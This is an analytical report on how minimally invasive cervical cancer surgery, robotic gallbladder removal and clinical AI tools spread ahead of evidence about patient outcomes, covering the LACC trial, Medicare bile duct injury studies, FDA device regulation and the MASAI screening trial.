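Surgeons reported the first keyhole radical hysterectomy in 1992, but few Americans used the method until the surgical robot became common. *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* (Melamed, Margul and colleagues, 2018) reports that minimally invasive surgery, which includes both ordinary keyhole and robotic operations, rose from 1.8% of American radical hysterectomies in 2006 to 31.1% in 2010. Surgeons had reason to expect the new method to be safe, because randomized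 trials in cancers of the colon, the stomach and the body of the uterus had found that patients lived as long after minimally invasive surgery as after open surgery. Nobody had completed such a trial in cervical cancer.

### Why the early studies were reassuring

Most of the early studies measured what happened around the time of the operation. *Review of Robotic Surgery in Gynecology* found seven studies that compared robotic with open radical hysterectomy, and all seven reported less blood loss and a shorter hospital stay with robotic surgery. Far fewer studies had good data on whether the cancer came back. One meta-analysis pooled 12 studies of keyhole surgery and found no difference in survival, but only two of the 12 had any data on overall survival.

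The studies that did follow patients for years were too small to measure the risk of death precisely. A Korean group led by Nam followed 526 women for a median of seven and a half years, and only 23 died. The estimated risk of death was 46% higher after keyhole surgery than after open surgery, but with so few deaths the true risk could have been anywhere from 40% lower to more than three times as high. The group reported no significant difference. Melamed and colleagues point out that this estimate is close to the one they later obtained from a much larger group of patients.

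Many studies also compared recent minimally invasive cases with older open ones. In Ong's interview *Ramirez* for The Cancer Letter, Pedro Ramirez, a gynecologic cancer surgeon at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, explains that they did so because most hospitals largely gave up open surgery once they had adopted the new method. The earlier patients had larger tumors and lower-quality scans, and those who needed further treatment mostly got radiation without chemotherapy. The recent patients should have done better, so equal results were a bad sign for the new method. In one such study, cancer returned in about 10% of each group, although bulky tumors were nearly three times as common in the open group.

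Unequal follow-up can also hide harm. Uppal and Rose (2020), in *Recurrence Rates in Patients With Cervical Cancer Treated With Abdominal Versus Minimally*, reviewed 815 operations and found recurrences in 9.1% of minimally invasive patients and 7.5% of open surgery patients. But the median follow-up was 30.7 months for minimally invasive patients and 44.6 months for open surgery patients, according to The ASCO Post's *cervical cancer recurrence open vs minimally invasive radical hysterectomy*. Dividing by follow-up gives about 3.6 recurrences per 100 patients a year after minimally invasive surgery and 2.0 after open surgery. This probably overstates the difference, since recurrences are most common in the first few years, but the raw percentages clearly understate it.

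### The LACC trial

Ramirez and colleagues began the Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial in 2008, when American surgeons had only just started to change their practice. Unlike most such trials, it started early enough, but recruitment took nine years. The 33 centers worldwide each enrolled an average of about two women a year. Some patients refused to take part because their referring doctor had said that minimally invasive surgery was better.

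Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*, describe a noninferiority trial like COST, the American colon cancer trial. They would accept minimally invasive surgery if the share of women alive and free of cancer at 4.5 years was at most 7.2 percentage points lower than with open surgery. To join, a center had to submit two unedited videos and its results from at least ten minimally invasive radical hysterectomies.

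In June 2017 the trial's safety committee noticed more deaths in one group and asked the investigators to stop enrolling patients, but did not say which group. After the centers sent in their missing follow-up data, the committee confirmed the imbalance in November and closed the trial to new patients, with 631 of the planned 740 women enrolled.

| | Open (312 women) | Minimally invasive (319 women) |
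|---|---|---|
| Free of cancer at 4.5 years | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| Alive at three years | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Recurrences | 7 | 27 |
| Deaths | 3 | 19 |
| Complications within six weeks | 25.7% | 25.3% |
| Median hospital stay | 5 days | 3 days |

The hazard ratio for recurrence or death from cervical cancer was 3.74 for minimally invasive surgery compared with open surgery (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 8.58). For death from any cause it was 6.00, but with only 22 deaths the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 20. The final analysis, *LACC Trial* (Ramirez and Coleman, 2024), had longer follow-up and gave a steadier estimate of 2.7. Survival at 4.5 years was 90.6% after minimally invasive surgery and 96.2% after open surgery.

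Patients who faced this risk went home two days earlier than those who had open surgery and had about as many complications. The shorter stay may matter less now. Ramirez told Ong that better care around the operation lets many open-surgery patients leave the next day.

### What the national records showed

Melamed and colleagues published their results on the same day as the trial, in October 2018. They used a national cancer database to study 2,461 women who had a radical hysterectomy between 2010 and 2013. Half had minimally invasive surgery, four in five of them with a robot. The minimally invasive group tended to be wealthier and have smaller tumors, so they would have been expected to live longer. The researchers weighted the records to make the two groups alike in age, tumor size, insurance and other recorded characteristics. Within four years, 9.1% of the minimally invasive group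 and 5.3% of the open group had died, and the hazard ratio for death was 1.65.

The researchers also looked at all patients together, which avoids bias from who chose which operation. Four-year survival after radical hysterectomy was stable between 2000 and 2006, then fell by 0.8% a year from 2006 to 2010 as the new method spread.

That fall is larger than the new method should have caused. The method's share of operations rose by about 29 percentage points. If it raised each of those patients' risk of death by 3.8 points, average survival would have dropped by 1.1 points over the four years, but the reported trend amounts to a drop of about 3% over the same period. Surgeons' first patients may have done worse than later ones, or something else may have changed at the same time. The estimate of the trend is also imprecise, and the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.3% a year, is consistent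 with the expected 1.1-point drop.

Other large studies also linked minimally invasive surgery to worse outcomes. The Cancer Letter's *UToronto researchers* reports that it was associated with double the rate of death and recurrence among nearly 1,000 women in Ontario.

### Why no surgeon could have noticed

American surgeons do only 1,500 to 1,700 radical hysterectomies a year, so ten a year would be a lot for one surgeon. Over four years, that surgeon would operate on 40 women. At the rates Melamed and colleagues found, about 3.6 of them would die within four years if they all had minimally invasive surgery, compared with 2.1 if they all had open surgery. The surgeon could easily miss this difference, because even at the higher rate there would be a 28% probability of two deaths or fewer.

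A surgeon would need about 720 patients in each group, or 72 years of each operation, to detect the difference reliably by the formula used earlier for bile duct injuries. Detecting LACC's larger difference in recurrence would take about 110 patients in each group, or 11 years of each operation. Few surgeons had a comparison group, because most had stopped doing open surgery.

Nothing looked wrong during the operation either. Melamed and colleagues found cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in 5.0% of minimally invasive cases and 4.4% of open ones, and surgeons removed slightly more lymph nodes with the minimally invasive method. Patients also bled less and went home sooner. A cut bile duct is plainly the result of the operation, but if a patient's cervical cancer returned two years later, her surgeon could not tell whether the method was responsible, because some cancers also return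 after open surgery.

*Surgery Advances in Gynecologic Tumors* describes a hospital that switched from doing all its radical hysterectomies by open surgery to doing all of them with a robot. The hospital compared its first 16 robotic patients with the 24 patients who had open surgery before them. The average stay fell from 7.2 days to 1.9, and wound complications fell from 29% to none. After LACC, the surgeons reviewed their 74 robotic cases and found a recurrence rate comparable to their open cases. They credited careful patient selection and precautions during surgery. They may have been right, but 74 patients are too few to tell.

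### Possible causes

The main suspected cause is the uterine manipulator, an instrument that surgeons insert through the cervix to move the uterus during minimally invasive surgery, and which may dislodge cancer cells. Like colon surgeons before him, Ramirez also suspects the carbon dioxide gas, because animal studies suggest that it helps loose cells take hold on the abdominal lining. Such spread would explain why cancer of the body of the uterus is different. That tumor usually stays enclosed while the surgeon removes the uterus, whereas a tumor on the cervix can be exposed to the abdominal cavity for some time.

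A Korean study of 128 women supports the idea. Cancer returned in 16% of patients (only about eight women) when surgeons cut the vagina from inside the gas-filled abdomen, and in 5% (about four) when they cut it from below. *The Impact of Surgical Practice on Oncological Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Radical Hysterectomy* cites a larger European study, SUCCOR, in which patients whose surgeons took protective measures had about the same risk of relapse as open-surgery patients. Neither study randomly assigned patients to a technique.

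*Minimally Invasive Surgery for Cervical Cancer in Light of the LACC Trial* describes a Mayo Clinic study of 333 women that makes another possible explanation less likely, that surgeons removed too little tissue. Patients who had robotic surgery had worse survival than those who had open surgery, even though pathologists remeasured the specimens and found them almost the same size in both groups.

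### The critics' case

The most common objection was that LACC tested an outdated method. By 2018 most American surgeons doing minimally invasive radical hysterectomies used a robot, but only 45 women in the trial had robotic surgery. Their results were 10.4 points worse than with open surgery, nearly the same gap as for ordinary keyhole surgery, but with so few patients the confidence interval ran from 24.7 points worse to 3.9 points better. The trial therefore can't establish whether robotic surgery is worse than open surgery. The American records are more informative, since most of the minimally invasive patients in them had robotic surgery, and their risk of death was 61% higher than after open surgery. However, national studies in Sweden and Denmark found no increase in recurrence or death with the robot.

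Critics also questioned the surgeons' skill. In *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* (2020), two European societies for keyhole and robotic surgery complained that nobody knew how the trial committee had judged the videos or how many surgeons it had rejected. They also noted that all the recurrences came from 14 of the 33 centers, which might mean that surgeons at a few centers operated badly.

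The clustering of recurrences at 14 centers is weak evidence that surgical skill differed between centers. If all 33 centers had enrolled the same number of women, chance would have spread the 34 recurrences across about 21 of them. But a few large centers usually enroll many of a trial's patients, so recurrences would be concentrated there even if everyone operated equally well. Ramirez and colleagues found no clear pattern of failure across sites.

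The critics' objection about experience is stronger. LACC required only ten operations per center, which is few for such a difficult procedure, and the trial cannot show what the most expert surgeons could achieve. But many American hospitals required even less of new robotic surgeons. If the method is safe only when experts perform it, most patients had no way of knowing whether their surgeon was qualified.

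### The FDA's warning and the uneven withdrawal

In February 2019 the FDA warned doctors and patients that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for preventing or treating cancer. It said its reviews of these devices had generally looked at complications in the first 30 days, which is too early to detect a cancer that returns after two years. The FDA advised surgeons and patients to discuss the risks and alternatives but did not forbid the operation.

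MD Anderson stopped performing minimally invasive radical hysterectomy as soon as its surgeons learned the trial's results, and an influential American guideline changed its advice for 2019. MD Anderson's *Turning a hypothesis on its head* describes shock and skeptical whispers in the audience when Ramirez first presented the findings in March 2018. Some surgeons had spent years perfecting the technique or built their reputations on it.

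Phillips, in *For Early-Stage Cervical Cancer, Minimally Invasive Surgery Declining*, reports on a study of nearly 2,500 American patients. Surgeons used minimally invasive methods for 58% of radical hysterectomies for early cervical cancer before LACC was published, and for 45% by March 2020. The share fell by about nine points a year, slightly faster than it had risen between 2006 and 2010 (about seven points a year), so surgeons did respond to the evidence. But the share was still more than three quarters of its earlier level. If 45% of about 1,600 patients a year still had minimally invasive surgery, with the extra risk that Melamed and colleagues measured, about 27 more women from each year's patients would die within four years.

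Academic hospitals changed much faster than community hospitals. David Sheyn, one of the researchers, told Phillips that findings can take five or six years to reach community practice, and that surgeons who believe they get their best results with the robot are less likely to switch. Emma Rossi, a gynecologic cancer surgeon in North Carolina, said smaller hospitals have fewer of the regular meetings where specialists review cases together. She expected the change to last because academic centers train the next generation of surgeons. Ramirez wanted hospitals to take responsibility for ensuring their surgeons followed the new standard, which they could do through privileging.

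### RACC and ROCC

Two randomized trials are now testing robotic surgery on its own. The first, Robot-assisted Approach to Cervical Cancer (RACC), randomized 900 women at European hospitals. Its first results appeared in October 2026, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026). Complications during the operation occurred in 5.7% of women who had robotic surgery and 10.0% of those who had open surgery, but most of the difference was in less serious events. About a third of each group had a complication within 30 days, and overall recovery was similar.

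*Robotic radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* says the investigators will measure the trial's main outcome, survival without recurrence, at five years. They have not yet reported it, and Karolinska Institutet warns against using the October results to judge whether robotic surgery is safe in terms of cancer outcomes. Those results suggest that the advantages that made the method popular are small when researchers compare similar patients treated in the same years. If so, even a modest increase in recurrence would outweigh them.

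Investigators in the American trial, ROCC, have published its design but no survival results. The trial compares disease-free survival three years after robotic and open surgery (Leitao and Walker, 2025, *ROCC/GOG-3043*), and the investigators expected to present results in 2030. By then, surgeons will have been using the robot for this cancer for more than 20 years.

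## 2010 to 2026: robotic gallbladder surgery and the return of bile duct injury

Surgeons had been removing gallbladders by keyhole surgery for two decades when some began using a robot to do it. In 2010 they used one for 211 of 147,341 gallbladder removals in Medicare patients (0.1%), and by 2019 the share had risen to 5.2%. Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023), who reported these figures in *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, also found more bile duct injuries with the robot than without it.

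### Why surgeons used a robot

*Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a white paper by Porter, Jorge and colleagues that SAGES issued in October 2025, makes the best case for the robot. It cites the robot's three-dimensional view and wristed instruments, which may help when the patient is very obese or the gallbladder is badly inflamed. The surgeon also works sitting down and controls the camera and all the instruments alone, which is useful in a small hospital with few skilled assistants.

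Some of these advantages help the surgeon and the hospital more than the patient, and they cost money. Kalata and colleagues cite one hospital where a robotic operation cost $8,870 on average and a keyhole operation cost $5,771. Insurers don't pay hospitals more for using the robot, but hospitals can advertise it to attract patients.

Surgeons also used gallbladder removal to learn the robot before attempting harder operations, because it is common and familiar. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) reports that it also helps surgeons meet their hospital's requirements for robotic privileges. The Medicare records fit this account. About 34% of robotic patients had planned surgery, compared with 15% of keyhole patients, and robotic patients were less likely to have an inflamed gallbladder.

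Surgeons need to practice with the robot, and later patients with other diseases may benefit from that practice. But the gallbladder patient takes the risk, and the same surgeon could have done the operation with ordinary keyhole instruments.

### What the Medicare records showed

Kalata and colleagues compared 25,084 patients who had robotic surgery with 1,001,004 who had keyhole surgery between 2010 and 2019. They counted only severe injuries, in which a surgeon had to join the bile duct to the bowel within a year.

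| Bile duct injury | Robotic | Keyhole |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Planned operations | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Urgent operations | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Hospitals doing the most robotic cases | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Hospitals doing the fewest robotic cases | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Instrumental-variable estimate | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Total complications were almost identical, at 20.5% and 20.6%, so a hospital that tracked only the total would have seen nothing wrong.

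The estimate in the last row of the table is meant to reduce the bias from surgeons choosing which patients got the robot. Some regions took up the robot much faster than others, so where patients lived affected which operation they had. If where they lived had no other effect on their risk of bile duct injury, comparing regions removes most of this bias. By this method, the robot roughly doubled the risk instead of tripling it.

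The lower figure is more believable. Planned operations had more injuries than urgent ones by either method, probably because most planned patients go home the same day and never appear in these records, so the planned patients who do appear are an unusual group. Robotic patients were more than twice as likely to be in that group. With the same mix of planned and urgent operations as the keyhole patients, the robotic patients would have had an injury rate between 0.4% and 0.5%, about twice the keyhole rate.

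Defenders of the robot replied that surgeons were using it on harder cases. Cody Mullens and colleagues tested this claim in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, which used Medicare records from 2010 to 2021. They scored each patient's predicted risk of complications and divided the patients into thirds by score.

| Patient's predicted risk | Robotic | Keyhole |
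|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Medium | 0.66% | 0.21% |
| High | 1.03% | 0.33% |

Low-risk patients were injured more often with the robot than high-risk patients were without it, which is hard to explain by sicker patients alone. But the three ratios are 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, with almost identical confidence intervals, which suggests they came from a single model that assumed the robot had the same effect on everyone. If so, the study shows that differences in recorded risk do not explain the excess, but it provides little evidence on whether the excess is smaller in difficult cases. The risk score also could not include how inflamed the gallbladder was.

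The third study, published in *JAMA Surgery* in May 2026, covered 2020 to 2023. FeedBagel's *Robotic Gallbladder Surgery Carries Double the Risk of Bile Duct Injury* reports that the study compared 58,045 robotic patients with 321,925 keyhole patients and found more than double the risk of an injury that needed surgical repair. The robot's share rose from 9.2% to 22.4% over those years. If the robot added 0.2 percentage points to the risk, as in the instrumental-variable estimate, it caused about 116 injuries among the robotic patients.

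The first two studies came from the same University of Michigan group and used many of the same patients, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The third study matters more because it covers later years, when more surgeons had experience with the robot.

The added risk of robotic surgery did not show up in national averages. *Contemporary Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* (2026) reports that bile duct injuries among Medicare inpatients fell from 0.19% in 2011 to 0.12% in 2021, counting keyhole and robotic operations together. Keyhole surgery was getting safer, and robotic surgery still made up too small a share of operations to reverse the trend.

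### Whether it takes 300 operations to learn

Sheetz and colleagues studied 4,443 surgeons and 15,145 robotic gallbladder removals in Medicare patients between 2010 and 2019. Surgeons also operate on younger people, so the researchers used Medicare's share of each hospital's patients to estimate each surgeon's total robotic cases. Even with this adjustment, 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten. The rate of bile duct injury fell with experience, and the researchers estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 operations to match the average rate for keyhole surgery.

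Very few surgeons can have done 300 robotic operations. Only 576 had done ten or more, and even if they had done every robotic operation in the study, they would have averaged 26 Medicare patients each. If Medicare covered 40% of patients, that would be about 66 patients of all ages. On the same assumption, a surgeon with 300 operations would have had 120 Medicare patients, so at most 126 surgeons could have reached 300, and the real number was probably much lower.

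Injuries are also rare at that end of the curve. At the keyhole rate of 0.23%, about two in a thousand Medicare patients would be injured, so one or two injuries more or fewer could change the estimate a lot. Surgeons who reach 300 operations also differ from those who stop after five, and may have been better with the robot from the start. Sheetz and colleagues repeated the analysis using only busy surgeons, which reduces the second problem but leaves even fewer injuries to count.

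The estimate of 300 to 450 cases is therefore a rough guess. Porter and colleagues cite a learning curve of 20 to 48 cases for gallbladder and liver surgery. Both could be right, since a surgeon may become quick with the robot long before becoming as safe with it as with keyhole instruments. The difference hardly matters for most patients, because a surgeon who has done fewer than ten cases is still learning by either estimate.

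### Studies that favor the robot

A 2025 study of commercial insurance claims found no difference in bile duct injuries between robotic and non-robotic operations. It covered more than 844,000 operations for acute gallbladder disease between 2016 and 2021, according to OR Manager's *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite similar injury rates* (2025). The robotic patients had more complications overall, longer stays and more drains. However, the claims did not record how severe the disease was, according to the Danish medical journal Ugeskrift for Læger, so surgeons may have been using the robot on harder cases. The missing severity data also make the equal injury rates hard to interpret, because equal rates would count in the robot's favor if its patients were harder cases.

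Kalata and colleagues also could not identify conversions from keyhole to open surgery in the billing records. If hospitals billed them as open operations, the keyhole group lost some of its worst cases. The robotic group would have lost a smaller share. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review separate from the SAGES white paper, reports conversion in under 1% of robotic cases at individual hospitals and 2% to 3% of keyhole cases.

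By a rough calculation, this could explain nearly a third of the gap in the instrumental-variable estimate. Open operations in the Medicare data had an injury rate of 2.9%. If 3% of keyhole operations and 1% of robotic ones were converted and had injuries at that rate, counting them in their original groups would raise the keyhole rate from 0.23% to about 0.31%, and the robotic rate by only about 0.02 percentage points.

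Hospital records describe the disease better than bills do, and some recent studies that use them favor robotic surgery. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) summarizes a study of 23,513 patients at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. Injuries occurred in 0.65% of robotic patients and 1.02% of keyhole patients, and the researchers adjusted for the severity of inflammation, the surgeon's caseload and the learning curve. The keyhole rate is more than four times the Medicare rate, probably because the study also counted minor injuries. The robotic group had only 23 injuries, and the difference between the groups could have been as small as 0.02 percentage points.

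A statewide study of Texas inpatients in 2024 also found fewer injuries with the robot, 0.27 per 1,000 compared with 0.79. But STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) notes that the study counted only 20 injuries and missed any discovered after the patient went home. Surgeons often fail to notice a cut duct during the operation, so the study may have missed much of the harm.

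The argument for the robot is strongest for surgeons who have already learned to use it. In *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more*, Painter (2026) reports that surgeons proficient in both methods had fewer conversions and serious complications with the robot, mostly in difficult operations and heavier patients. Results were no better with the robot in easier operations on leaner patients, and it cost more at every level of risk.

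These results can all be true because the Medicare studies measured what happened when thousands of surgeons, most of them beginners, took up the robot, while Painter describes what experienced surgeons can do with it. An expert may be right to choose the robot for a badly inflamed gallbladder, but that doesn't justify a beginner using it in an easy case, where even experts gained nothing.

By the formula used earlier, a randomized trial would need about 11,700 patients in each arm to distinguish a bile duct injury rate of 0.4% from one of 0.2%. The STaRLING trial is comparing robotic and laparoscopic surgery at a single center, with complications within 30 days as its main measure, according to Omnicuris' *robotic vs laparoscopic cholecystectomy starling trial*. It is very unlikely to determine whether the two methods differ in their rates of bile duct injury.

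### What SAGES recommended

Porter and colleagues proposed that hospitals grant robotic privileges in stages; they did not ask surgeons to stop. A surgeon would first show competence in keyhole gallbladder removal and learn how to detach the robot in an emergency, then reach a set standard on a simulator. Next, the surgeon would perform a number of proctored operations, for example eight to twelve, including patients with obesity and acute inflammation. The proctor would confirm that the surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety, an anatomy check that should precede any cut. After that, the surgeon could operate alone, but only on the kinds of case already mastered, and the hospital would review video from a few operations each year.

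The proposal is much stricter than usual practice, since the hospital policies that Huffman and colleagues reviewed required an average of 3.2 proctored cases. The video review is the most valuable part because it tests how the surgeon identifies the duct, the step where most injuries begin. Eight to twelve cases is still well short of the learning curve of 20 to 48 cases that the white paper cites, and hospitals are free to ignore the proposal. At least five of the white paper's 19 listed authors disclosed ties to Intuitive, though the plan would make it harder for new surgeons to start using the company's product.

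Mullens and colleagues went further and suggested that surgeons learn to use the robot on other familiar operations. Groin hernia repair is the obvious candidate because surgeons already train on it and it does not put the bile duct at risk.

### Why the protections of the 1990s did not work

Surgeons in 2010 had several protections that the pioneers of keyhole surgery had lacked. They had learned gallbladder removal under supervision as residents. They knew about the critical view of safety, which a SAGES program promoted from 2015. Hospital credentialing committees were used to asking for proctored cases.

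Surgeons usually already had privileges to remove gallbladders, so they needed only to qualify on the robot. The committees should have checked that they could identify the bile ducts while using it, but Porter and colleagues found no such requirement, and no set number of proctored cases. Reddick and Olsen had started keyhole surgery in much the same way in 1988, by combining two privileges they already held.

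Surgeons also did not always follow the safety rules. Porter and colleagues cite a review of 50 publicly available videos of robotic gallbladder removal, in which only four surgeons achieved the critical view. Surgeons who post videos may not be typical, but keyhole surgeons often skip the step too. A large study found it documented in fewer than 60% of operations. Surgeons took X-rays of the bile ducts in 4.8% of robotic cases and 9.1% of keyhole cases, perhaps because the robot's arms get in the way of the X-ray machine. Many relied instead on the robot's built-in camera, which shows the ducts glowing after an injection of dye. This method works less well in patients with obesity or severe inflammation, who need the help most. Porter and colleagues suspect that the robot's clear, steady picture gave some surgeons a false sense of security.

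Few surgeons would have learned of the risk of bile duct injury from their own results, because at an injury rate of 0.7%, a surgeon who does ten robotic operations has a 93% chance of causing no such injuries.

A national registry could have found the problem sooner. In 1992, the NIH panel had asked for one covering every keyhole gallbladder removal, and Porter and colleagues were still asking for registries of robotic operations in 2025. Without one, researchers had to work from billing records, and Kalata and colleagues published their results in September 2023, when the robot's share was already above 20%. Intuitive had better data in its own database of hospital health records. *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy* (Abou Assali, Li and colleagues, 2025) used that database to compare robotic and keyhole operations, and some of the researchers worked for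 Intuitive.

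## 2018 to 2026: how clinical AI spread, and the first harms

By the end of 2017, the FDA had authorized fewer than 90 medical devices that used AI. By September 2026 the total was 1,614, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three quarters are for radiology, where they sharpen scans or help to read them. The total counts authorized devices, whether or not any hospital uses them. It leaves out most of the AI that doctors now use every day, because much of that software never goes through device review.

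### Devices the FDA has authorized

Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 (96%) reached the market through 510(k) clearance and 21 through premarket approval. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the older devices that companies cite as predicates often contained no AI.

Few of these devices have been tested in trials that measured patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device authorized by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search probably missed trials that did not name the product. Many of the devices also do modest jobs, such as measuring an organ on a scan, that don't warrant a trial counting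 deaths. Even so, three is very few for a list that includes programs meant to find cancers and strokes.

The FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will change little afterward, but AI developers expect to keep updating theirs. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan that lists future changes and how they will test them. They can then make those changes without a new application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

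The agency also has fewer people to review these products. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that a unit of about 40 AI specialists lost around 15 in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads have nearly doubled since. The health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

Mesko reports that none of the authorized devices uses generative AI, which produces new text or images, as ChatGPT does. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* mentions a partial exception, UpDoc, a cleared product whose voice agent talks to patients in a limited role. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices and asked for comments by October 19.

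Under FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, while clinicians use its device in a Medicare payment program for chronic conditions. FDA expects the company to collect data on the results and apply for authorization later. Four companies had joined by September 2026, and two of their products use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. One of the two helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs.

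### Decision support outside device review

The 2016 law exempts decision-support software from device review only if it meets four conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and it must make recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

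In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its enforcement of these conditions but did not change its interpretation of the law. Its 2022 guidance had required a list of options, which made little sense where only one treatment was suitable. The agency now says it will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, such as a particular approved drug, if only one is "clinically appropriate", but it has not defined that phrase. It still holds that a clinician making an urgent decision may not have time to review the software's reasons, so software for urgent decisions is generally still regulated as a device.

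The guidance does not mention AI, although the FDA had announced it as part of its work on AI. This makes the fourth condition hard to apply to language models. A model can produce a fluent explanation with references that a doctor can check, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

The developer makes the first judgment about whether its own product is exempt. If it decides the product is exempt, it files nothing, and a hospital that buys the software has only the developer's evidence and the hospital's own tests to rely on.

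### Record systems, note-writing assistants and chatbots

Many hospitals get AI from the company that supplies their electronic records. Epic is the largest supplier in the United States, and its customers can switch on a prediction model without a separate purchase, which is a strong reason to choose Epic's version. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health systems have dropped some AI products because Epic made them redundant, and others because patients ignored them. Outside products are also connecting to the records, including ChatGPT for Healthcare, which gained a link to Epic in 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*).

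Note-writing assistants listen to a consultation and draft a record, which the clinician corrects and signs. The FDA has signaled that it regards this kind of software as administrative support. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026) describes a survey in which 52% of health systems said they used AI for clinical documentation, more than for any other purpose. More than 90% had installed AI from an outside company. Nearly all tested such tools first, but the tests ranged from formal protocols to small informal pilots, and only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. The survey reached little more than two dozen leaders, so 44% is about 11 organizations, and the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly two thirds.

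Doctors can also use a chatbot without asking the hospital. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they used AI. The association's earlier surveys found 38% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. AI use has spread nearly as fast as keyhole gallbladder surgery did, but the figures are not equivalent because a physician who uses AI only to summarize journal articles counts as a user.

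| Route | Who decides to adopt it | Evidence they usually have |
|---|---|---|
| FDA-authorized device | Hospital or radiology practice | Comparison with an earlier device, often on stored scans |
| Decision support outside device review | Hospital, after the developer judges it exempt | The developer's own studies |
| Model built into the record system | Hospital, by switching it on | The supplier's figures, sometimes a local test |
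| Note-writing assistant | Hospital, then each clinician | Short pilots, and since 2025 a few randomized trials |
| General chatbot | The individual clinician | Personal experience |

### Breast screening with AI

The best trial of clinical AI so far is MASAI, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, which led the trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

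The investigators randomized 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) used the rate of interval cancers as its main measure. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be dangerous, so a program that found many harmless tumors but missed aggressive ones would do badly on this measure.

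| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Kristina Lång, who led the research, told AuntMinnie that AI could help radiologists find more cancers "safely and efficiently".

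The MASAI trial does not establish that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, the figure given in the press release that ecancer carried as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI, like COST in colon cancer, was a noninferiority trial. It succeeded as one because AI was not appreciably worse, and AI also cut the work of reading mammograms by nearly half. The increase in cancers found at screening is better established, although some of them may have been slow tumors that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths.

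Hospitals should also be careful about applying the MASAI result elsewhere. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. An American clinic would need to know whether one radiologist does better with AI than without it, which MASAI did not test.

### Note-writing assistants and language-model advice

Trials of note-writing assistants have mostly measured the effect on doctors. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomized 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two commercial assistants or to usual practice. Compared with usual practice, one product cut the time spent on each note by 9.5%, or about half a minute on a five-minute note, and the other made no significant difference. Physicians used the assistants in only about a third of visits, so the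 saving may be larger for those who use one at every visit. Physicians also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, by Afshar and colleagues (2025), found that clinicians felt less exhausted when they had an AI assistant. Hospitals that are losing doctors to burnout may value this more than the minutes saved. Neither trial was designed to test whether errors in the notes harmed patients. A wrong dose or a missing allergy may harm a patient months later, when another doctor relies on the record.

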